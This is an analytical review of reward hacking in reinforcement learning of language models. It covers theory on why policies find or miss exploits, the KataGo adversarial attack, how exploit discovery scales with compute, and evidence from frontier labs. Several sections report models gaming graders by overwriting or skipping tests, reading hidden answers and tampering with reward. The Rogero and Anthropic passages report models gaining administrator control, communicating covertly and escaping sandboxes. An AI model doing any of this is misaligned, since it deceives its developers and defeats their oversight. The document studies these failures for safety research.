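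The result depends on how quickly large errors in the reward become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model, except that one rollout in 100,000 produces an answer whose reward is too high by about a million. Its average reward then rises by 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is roughly $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$, where $\alpha$ is the new probability of these answers and $q$ the old one. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed, then $q$ is $10^{-18}$ and the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the chance is $e^{-t}$, which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence is about 10.

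When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can make the same gain in reward with even less divergence from the reference model by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence, while the true value of their answers is no better than the reference model's. Such an exploit would remain a tiny minority of rollouts and still account for nearly all the gain in reward, so keeping it rare would not prevent it from misdirecting training.

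These policies exist mathematically, but training may not find them. An answer with a probability of $10^{-18}$ would never turn up in a real run unless training had first made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow, which could leave room for real improvement. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty eventually raises the true value without bound. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

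Their measurements suggest that current reward models produce light-tailed rewards, which is the safe case. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, and found that the rewards were roughly normal. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret. A direct search for high-scoring text also found no string that would gain much reward for little divergence. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward for a divergence of 13.35.

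### Settling on a worse action

Even without a penalty, a policy can end up never taking the action with the highest reward. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens when a policy learns from its own samples.

They analyse a single choice among several actions, each with a fixed positive reward. An exact natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Training to convergence between resets has the same effect, with $\eta = 1/\beta$. Repeated steps converge to the best action exponentially fast, while plain policy gradient converges more slowly.

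When actions are sampled, the faster method becomes unreliable. Every action earns a positive reward, so sampling a worse action makes the policy more likely to sample it again. Whether this can continue forever depends on how fast the probabilities of the other actions fall.

As an illustration, suppose the better action starts at 1% and each draw of the worse one cuts that probability by a tenth. The chance that the policy never draws the better action is

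$$(1-0.01)(1-0.009)(1-0.0081)\cdots \approx 0.90.$$

About nine in ten such runs would never try the better action, however long they lasted. Suppose instead that the probability shrinks more slowly, to $0.01/(1+0.1t)$ after $t$ draws. Every run then eventually tries the better action, but half of them take more than about 10,000 draws and a tenth take more than about 100 billion. Both cases start with the same probability, so the update rule alone determines whether the better action is prevented or only delayed.

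Mei and colleagues measure this with a *committal rate*. If a policy samples one action forever and the total probability of the others shrinks as $1/t^{\alpha}$, the committal rate is $\alpha$. They prove that a method certain to reach the best action cannot have a rate above 1 for any worse action. Plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, and sampled natural gradient has an infinite rate. They also prove that, within a broad class of methods, any method that converges faster than $1/t$ has some chance of settling on the wrong action.

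They use this to explain why the results of popular methods related to natural gradient vary so much between random seeds, and why it helps to run several copies and keep the best. This practice is risky when runs can adopt exploits. If a tenth of runs adopt a high-scoring exploit, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 runs does, and a developer who keeps the top scorer will pick a run that exploits.

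The theory does not transfer directly to GRPO, where a group of samples with equal rewards produces no update. An honest solution that already dominates therefore does not keep pushing a rare exploit's probability down. Most of that drop happens earlier, while groups still contain both successes and failures. An exploit left at about 0.03%, like the rare answer in the earlier toy model, would still be sampled occasionally, so its adoption would only be delayed unless training on other problems pushed the rate lower. Wong and colleagues' models that had not hacked by step 400 or by step 800 may have settled in this way, but a slow rise from a very low rate would have looked the same.

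### Convergence that takes too long

Plain policy gradient avoids permanent commitment, but its guarantee puts no useful limit on the time. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task that shows how long it can take. The task is a chain of situations, called states, in which the policy has at most three actions to choose from. Training uses exact gradients, so no bad luck in sampling can interfere. The policy still needs at least

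$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to get reasonably close to the best result. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many moves ahead they matter.

The exponent comes from delays that build on one another. Each main state in the chain takes at least about as many steps as the state two places before it, raised to the power of 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the following ones, again two places apart, take at least 5.6 million and 13 billion.

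In Li and colleagues' task, the initial policy chooses uniformly, so no action is rare at the start. An exploit that needs many moves could therefore be extremely slow to learn even if each move is common, provided the value of early moves depends on getting the later ones right. Li and colleagues designed the task to be hard, so their formula describes a worst case and doesn't estimate how long a typical coding exploit would take to learn. Exact natural gradient solves the same kind of task without the explosive growth in learning time, but Mei and colleagues' result shows that the method becomes risky when it has to rely on samples.

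### Which reward errors attract probability

An exploit is a reward error in which the measured reward is high but the true value is low. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which reward errors change a policy. The analysis uses a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. Each output has a list of features, which determines how training on one output affects the others.

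One of their theorems concerns wrong rewards on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. Over any fixed training time, a policy trained with these wrong rewards stays close to one trained with the correct rewards, provided the outputs are rare enough. This holds even with exact gradients, which take every output into account, so the effect is not only due to rare outputs going unsampled.

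The outputs have to be much rarer as training gets longer. With features of length 1, an error of 1 and a tolerance of one percentage point, the theorem covers a one-in-a-billion exploit for about 1.7 units of time. The formula in the last section suggests that plain policy gradient would take about a billion units to adopt such an exploit, so the theorem's bound is very conservative. The theorem also gives no protection over unlimited time, so for exploits it shows only a delay, although Shang and colleagues call these errors benign.

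A second theorem helps to explain how honest work can delay an exploit. It concerns the trap in the last section's three-action example, where a policy first moves towards a common output with a mediocre reward. If the best output starts at a low enough probability $p$ and the remaining outputs earn little, escaping takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ units of time. If the mediocre output earned the minimum instead, the policy would need at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ units. When $p$ is one in a million, these bounds are 2.9 million and one million units, ignoring constants.

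Shang and colleagues mainly study cases where the highest-reward output is the one the developer wants, but the same trap delays an exploit that earns slightly more reward than honest work. Reinforcing honest work makes the exploit more likely if the two outputs have similar features, and less likely if their features point in opposite directions. Shang and colleagues show that in the second case the policy may never reach the highest-reward output, even with exact gradients. Opposed features can therefore prevent an exploit entirely, but nobody knows how to tell whether a language model's features for honest programming and test-overwriting are opposed in this way.

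They also observed the trap in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. When each instruction earned half the reward and one was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could lead it to learn both. With other pairs of instructions, partial rewards worked well and the all-or-nothing reward failed, as it did in DELTA. A developer therefore can't rely on partial rewards to hold back an exploit with several parts, since they might instead help the model learn it.

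### The weakness that self-play left in KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, missed a winning strategy despite long reinforcement learning. It learns by *self-play*, meaning it plays against itself and trains on the results. It had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days when Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for a way to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

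Researchers trained an adversary to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights, first faced an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. After training with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards and loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Giving KataGo more time to search possible continuations before each move helps only partly. The number of *visits* measures how many positions it examines. At ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

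Self-play rewards winning, so a version of KataGo that had discovered this attack would have been rewarded for beating its own copy with it. KataGo would then presumably have learned to defend against the attack. But both players in self-play make the same error. A network that rates a ring as safe is unlikely to attack one, so the games rarely produce the positions that would correct the error.

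Later defences tested this explanation. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, which shows that KataGo's network could learn to handle these positions once they appeared in training. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different version of the ring.

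In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried stronger defences. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary searched for an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. They also trained a new Go program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which processes the board in small patches. The table gives the results for the adversaries trained against each version.

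| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Seeded positions, May 2023 network | 47% | 4,096 |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many the defender could train against.

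The transformer result makes KataGo's architecture an unlikely cause of the weakness. Random commitment is also unlikely, because independently trained Go programs share the weakness. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore, and it may get stuck with a way of judging ring-shaped groups that works in its own games but fails badly in others.

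Missing positions explain why the weakness lasted through the original training, but they only partly explain what happened later. The defended networks trained on many rings and still failed on new variants that humans find no harder than the old ones. They had learned fixes for particular shapes rather than the general rule. Visiting the relevant positions is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

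We also can't say that self-play could never have found the attack. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Nobody has run KataGo's original procedure for a hundred times as long, and finding the attack that way may have needed more compute than the budget allowed. Still, training aimed directly at finding the weakness succeeded with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. If an ordinary run never finds an exploit, a developer cannot conclude that a different training set-up would also miss it.

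### Would a model ever try to tamper with its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner bases a broader argument on the same gap between what would be rewarded and what a policy tries. He discusses agents that would *wirehead*, or take control of their own reward signal. Many people expected reinforcement learning to produce such agents because no other behavior could earn as much reward.

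Turner replies that the theorems behind this expectation assume thorough exploration. *Value iteration*, for example, repeatedly passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it, until the agent heads there from anywhere. A person trained this way could end up crossing the world for a drug they had never tried. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real training never meets the theorems' conditions.

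He adds a reason why capable agents might avoid the reward button on purpose. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Training reinforces whatever led the robot to deal with the rubbish. If the robot later understands what the button does, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of dealing with rubbish. If its aim is to tidy up, it would therefore leave the button alone.

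Mei and colleagues' theorem and the KataGo case support the part of Turner's argument about exploration. A learner can miss the highest-reward strategy for as long as anyone trains it, and in some settings forever. But Turner's conclusion does not hold for every kind of interference with a grader, because some models in the onset experiments learned to overwrite their tests or rewrite the program that checked their answers.

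Turner accepts that an agent that presses the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. But coding environments often let the model edit the files that determine its reward from the first step of training. An agent's reluctance to cheat doesn't protect against accidental exploits like the early ones EleutherAI recorded.

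These results do not refute the claim about what agents come to value, because a model can learn to write "silver" or to overwrite tests without caring about reward itself. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. None of the onset experiments offered that choice. Prime Intellect's model, for example, had no access to the reward mechanism.

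The evidence on whether models reason about the grader before they exploit it is mixed. Beigi and colleagues found that the model's score for understanding and exploiting the tests rose about 40 steps before its hacking rate did. This shows a growing ability to reason about what earns reward. But their questions directly prompted that reasoning, so it may have played little part in the model's ordinary attempts. Turner's essay also leaves open what changes when training starts from a pre-trained language model, which has already been trained on text about tests, rewards and cheating.

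A model that deliberately avoided an exploit would have to do so very consistently. A run of 10,000 steps with 256 rollouts each has 2.56 million rollouts in which the model could slip. To keep the chance of even one slip below 10%, it would have to slip in fewer than about one in 24 million rollouts. A single slip might do little, since an update that raises the exploit's log-odds by 0.05 makes it only about 5% more likely. But the model's aversion would have to bring the rate back down before the next slip, and keep doing so for the rest of the run.

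## What does more training compute predict for the discovery of exploits?

Every rollout is another chance for a policy to produce an exploit by accident, so a run with more compute should find more of them. If an exploit has a fixed probability $p$ in each rollout, the earlier formula for a group of rollouts also gives the chance that it appears at least once in a run of $N$ rollouts, which is about $1-e^{-pN}$ for small $p$.

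Deng and colleagues drew just over 19.3 million rollouts across 325 SimHack runs, and the smallest run in the table below is about as long as the average of those. The two larger sizes are illustrative.

| Probability per rollout | 60,000 rollouts | 10 million rollouts | 1 billion rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 5.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
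| One in a billion | 0.006% | 1% | 63% |

A run of $N$ rollouts will almost certainly produce any exploit much more common than $1/N$ and will probably miss any that is much rarer. A hundred times as many rollouts lowers that boundary by a factor of a hundred.

The number of rollouts can grow more slowly than training compute. If a developer uses a hundred times as much compute on rollouts that are ten times as long, the number of rollouts grows only tenfold, although each one leaves more room for an exploit. The policy can also find a loophole only in environments that contain it. If one environment in a thousand does, a run of a billion rollouts gives the policy about a million chances to find it.

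An exploit that appears may still not spread. In the earlier onset example, adoption took about 20 times as many rollouts as the first appearance. At that ratio, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about 14 times in 10 million rollouts, but its rate would only have doubled by the end. A one-in-a-billion exploit would need about 20 billion rollouts to be adopted.

Where an exploit first appears also affects how strongly it encourages hacking on other problems. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank training problems by this effect. The top-ranked problem was about colouring a grid, and the model had written a program for it that returned stored answers for three particular inputs and zero for everything else.

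### Many exploits at once

Training environments can contain many loopholes, some much easier to find than others. To see how the number of discoveries might grow, suppose that the number of exploits with a probability above $x$ is $Cx^{-a}$, where $C$ is a constant and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Each exploit appears with probability $1-e^{-pN}$, and adding these probabilities over all the exploits gives an expected number of discoveries of about

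$$\int_0^\infty N e^{-xN}\,Cx^{-a}\,dx = C\,\Gamma(1-a)\,N^a,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant for any given $a$. With $a = 0.5$, a hundred times as many rollouts finds ten times as many exploits. With $a = 0.25$ it finds about three times as many, and with $a = 0.75$ about 32 times.

For example, suppose ten exploits have a probability above one in 10,000, and $a = 0.5$. Then 100 exploits have a probability above one in a million, and 1,000 have a probability above one in 100 million. A run of 60,000 rollouts would find about 43 exploits, a run of 10 million about 560, and a run of a billion about 5,600. In the run of 10 million, only about 70 of the 560 would be common enough to take over before the run ended, assuming again that adoption takes 20 times as long as discovery and that exploits do not affect one another.

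The value 0.5 is an illustration, not a measurement. The power law is also an assumption, and it must eventually fail if the number of loopholes is finite, because discoveries then level off.

A developer who keeps records of exploits could estimate $a$ from the fraction seen exactly once, because under this power law the expected number seen exactly once is $a$ times the expected number seen at all. If 30 of 60 known exploits have appeared only once, $a$ is about 0.5, and many more probably remain. If only three of the 60 have appeared once, $a$ is about 0.05, and further training of the same kind should find few new ones. The developer would need to use rollouts sampled before reinforcement changed the exploits' probabilities, and the estimate would miss any exploit that monitoring cannot detect.

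### Why the probabilities change during training

Assuming a fixed $p$ is reasonable for exploits found by accident, but a model that reasons about how its work will be graded can find exploits that random variation would hardly ever produce. Suppose an exploit takes four unusual actions, each with an independent 1% chance of occurring by accident. All four occur in one rollout in 100 million. If the model comes up with the exploit through reasoning in one rollout in 1,000 and carries it out successfully in half of those rollouts, the exploit appears in one rollout in 2,000, or 50,000 times as often.

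The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems found simple exploits by accident or needed a long time to learn them, whereas recent models often reason about their evaluation and then take several steps to get round it. The post suggests that reinforcement learning encourages this by rewarding persistence, creativity and a willingness to try unlikely solutions when nothing better is available. It also notes that many recent exploits would have been too difficult for any model before 2024. More training could therefore raise $p$ as well as $N$.

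*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) explains how reasoning can make an exploit more likely. If a model has just written that a task seems hard and that it might skip some of the tests, skipping them becomes a more natural continuation than an honest fix. The model then needs only a plausible train of thought to reach the exploit, and such a train of thought may be much more common than the exploit itself. EleutherAI's finding that most early exploits were accidents came from a smaller model, so it may not hold for models that reason more about their graders.

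Knowledge of an exploit can also make it easier to find without any extra reinforcement learning. To test this, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute used open models to repeat an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described three ways to cheat in a coding environment, then ran reinforcement learning in that environment without mentioning the exploits.

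Both Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, learned to cheat in each of two runs. Neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion weights, did so in either run. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most of the settings tested. The GPT-OSS models could evidently carry out the exploits, but training on documents about the exploits was not enough to make these models start using them. Before reinforcement learning, the documents had done little to raise any model's rate of cheating, so that rate did not predict which models would learn to cheat.

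Learning one exploit can lead a model to others. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack during reinforcement learning and could sometimes find new exploits in unfamiliar environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to break out of its sandbox, the isolated system it runs in. Before this training, the model misbehaved less. If finding some exploits makes a model more likely to find others, discoveries could grow faster than $N^a$.

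Two things work against exploits. A learnable honest solution competes with the exploit, as it did in Countdown-Code, and developers patch the exploits they find. While training a frontier model at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues saw two exploits spread to nearly every coding environment. In one, the model exited the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that made the testing software skip them. Use of each exploit fell sharply once the team fixed the bug that allowed it.

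In the many-exploits model, patching slows discovery but doesn't end it. If $a = 0.5$ and a developer patches every exploit found in one run, a second run of the same length finds about 41% as many new exploits as the first. A second run a hundred times as long finds about nine times as many as the first.

A capable model can also look for a way around a patch. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two examples. When the Qwen team blocked certain commands that agents were using on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried others. At OpenAI, models in training spent over two months exploiting an internal software management system, at first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company revoked the models'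 access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

### Two early measurements

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They then trained agents whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

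Larger networks earned more measured reward but did worse on the true objective for five of the nine rewards. In four of these cases, performance on the true objective dropped suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, for example, the true objective was short journeys, but the measured reward was high average speed. Smaller networks let cars on a slip road join the motorway, while larger ones stopped those cars completely to keep motorway traffic fast.

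These sudden changes appeared as the networks grew, so they are not evidence that longer training suddenly produces new exploits. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in the Atari game, where more training at first raised both the measured and the true reward, then raised the measured reward while lowering the true one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a smoother pattern. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones and measured what happened to the true score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

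$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The score rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls. According to the formula, it is back at its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times the distance at the peak.

This gives a rough prediction about training time. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to steps. If both patterns held for long enough, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose all its gains.

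The same amount of extra compute does less damage in *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. The true score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which is only about $\ln n - 1$ for large $n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the true score peaks at about 150 samples and returns to its starting value at about 24 million. The team chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. Results from a small amount of optimisation can therefore predict results from a larger amount when the model and the reward stay the same.

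Model size mattered less in Gao and colleagues' experiments than in Pan and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between measured and true scores was nearly the same for both. The two studies also measure different things. A reward model makes errors of many sizes on nearly every answer, so a policy can exploit them gradually, while the controller in Pan and colleagues' traffic task either stops the merging cars or does not.

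*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. None of these formulas predicts how many distinct exploits a run will discover.

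### Evidence from frontier models

Developers report that exploits have become more complicated as they have scaled up reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues report this for OpenAI's models, though they call the evidence anecdotal. Besides the two exploits that spread almost everywhere, they found many that worked only on particular problems. The model decompiled files that contained the reference solution, read expected answers out of test files, and wrote its own versions of whole software libraries so that their checks would pass.

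The number of exploits a developer counts depends on how it looks for them. Baker and colleagues used a language model to monitor the training run. The monitor caught 60% of the uses of the two widespread exploits when it had access only to the trained model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also had access to the model's reasoning. A developer that improves its monitoring between two models can therefore record more exploits even if the models behave identically.

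Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that exploits and faulty set-ups had begun to appear faster than it could filter or repair them. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including exploits, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In February, it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In a later assessment, Anthropic says reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

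The pace at which developers add environments may matter as much as the length of each run. Suppose that every environment has its own loopholes, distributed as in the earlier model, and that $N$ rollouts are shared equally among $E$ environments. The expected number of discoveries is then proportional to

$$E\left(\frac{N}{E}\right)^a = E^{1-a}N^a.$$

With $a = 0.5$, ten times as many rollouts in the same environments yield about three times as many exploits. If the number of environments grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, the number of exploits found grows in proportion to compute for any value of $a$, so ten times the compute yields ten times as many. The number of people available to review them may not grow as fast.

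METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR (2026) could not measure its abilities reliably. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but did not publish the rate.

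The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Cheating must have been common on the long tasks that determine the estimate. But METR tested a finished model, so we can't tell from these results how many exploits the model found in training or how much compute that took.

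Rogero concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. Cursor, a coding software company, found that more capable models generally hack more often, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, gave the same result except among Claude models. On SpecBench, more capable models hacked less often. MIRI has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, so it had little reason to play down a rising trend.

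A better model can carry out more sophisticated exploits than a weaker one, but it may hack less often because it can also solve more tasks honestly. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which Rogero summarises, models that did not hack on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. Hacking could therefore become less common with each new model on a fixed set of tasks, but more common if the tasks get harder as models improve.

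### Separating compute from everything else

Successive models also differ in size, pre-training data, training environments and safety training, so a higher hacking rate in a newer model is weak evidence about the effect of compute. Tests vary too, and METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate ranged from 70% to 95% depending on the prompt, and was still 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat.

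Comparisons within a single run avoid most of these differences. In one of Baker and colleagues' experiments, a less advanced model trained in coding environments that let it edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. The share of solutions that cheated rose steadily during training. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a version of the model o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed. In both cases, exploitation increased with more reinforcement learning while other conditions stayed fixed. However, these results mainly measure how far training amplifies a tendency the model already has, rather than how many new exploits it finds.

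SimHack comes closer to a controlled series because its runs deliberately vary the training recipe. But each environment had one main loophole, and runs averaged only about 230 steps. The data show when a known exploit becomes common, but they don't show how the number of exploits grows as runs get a hundred or a thousand times longer.

The 2025 post on deliberate reward hacking proposed a more direct experiment to measure how the frequency of hacking changes with the amount of reinforcement learning. To test the many-exploits model as well, researchers would need environments with many loopholes, such as EleutherAI's coding problems. They could train copies of one starting model for very different lengths of time and count the distinct exploits in each run. They would also have to leave the loopholes unpatched and use the same monitoring throughout. Runs without reinforcement, in which the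 model's weights never change, would show how much of the growth in distinct exploits comes from sampling alone.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Ideally, developers would estimate the probability of a rare exploit before a long training run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for a related problem. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who send billions, and some of the users' prompts may be much more likely to cause harmful behaviour than any in the test.

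The method uses the probability that each prompt produces a given behaviour, even when that probability is too small for the behaviour to appear in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the value such that only one prompt in $n$ has a higher probability of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln Q(n)$ often falls as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by roughly the same factor. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

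For example, suppose $Q$ is one in a million at 100 prompts and one in 10,000 at 1,000 prompts, so its logarithm has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If the logarithm shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, $Q$ is about 0.2% at 10,000 prompts and 1.7% at 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have shown nothing.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts that asked how to make dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all such tests, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method assuming a log-normal distribution. It also worked fairly well for other behaviours, such as choosing answers that would increase the model's own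 power.

A developer could use the same approach to estimate where a known exploit will first appear. If the exploit's probability varies widely between training problems, the first instances will probably come from the few problems where it is highest, and an average over a small sample could miss those problems. But tiny probabilities are harder to measure for exploits than they were in most of Jones and colleagues' experiments, which calculated the probability of one specific sentence or keyword. A model provides that probability directly, whereas a coding exploit can take many forms. When they instead counted any answer that contained the relevant keyword, they had to draw 100 to 500 answers for each prompt.

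The forecasts also assume that the model and the source of the prompts stay the same, but reinforcement learning changes the model at every step. A forecast from the starting policy could be badly wrong once the model has learned a related exploit or begun to reason about its grader. Repeating the measurement at regular checkpoints would help, because each forecast would then cover only a short stretch of training. The method requires a developer to specify the behaviour in advance, so it cannot estimate the probability of an exploit nobody has thought of. The power law Jones and colleagues found describes how one behaviour's probability varies across prompts, so it does not give the exponent $a$, which describes how probability varies across exploits.
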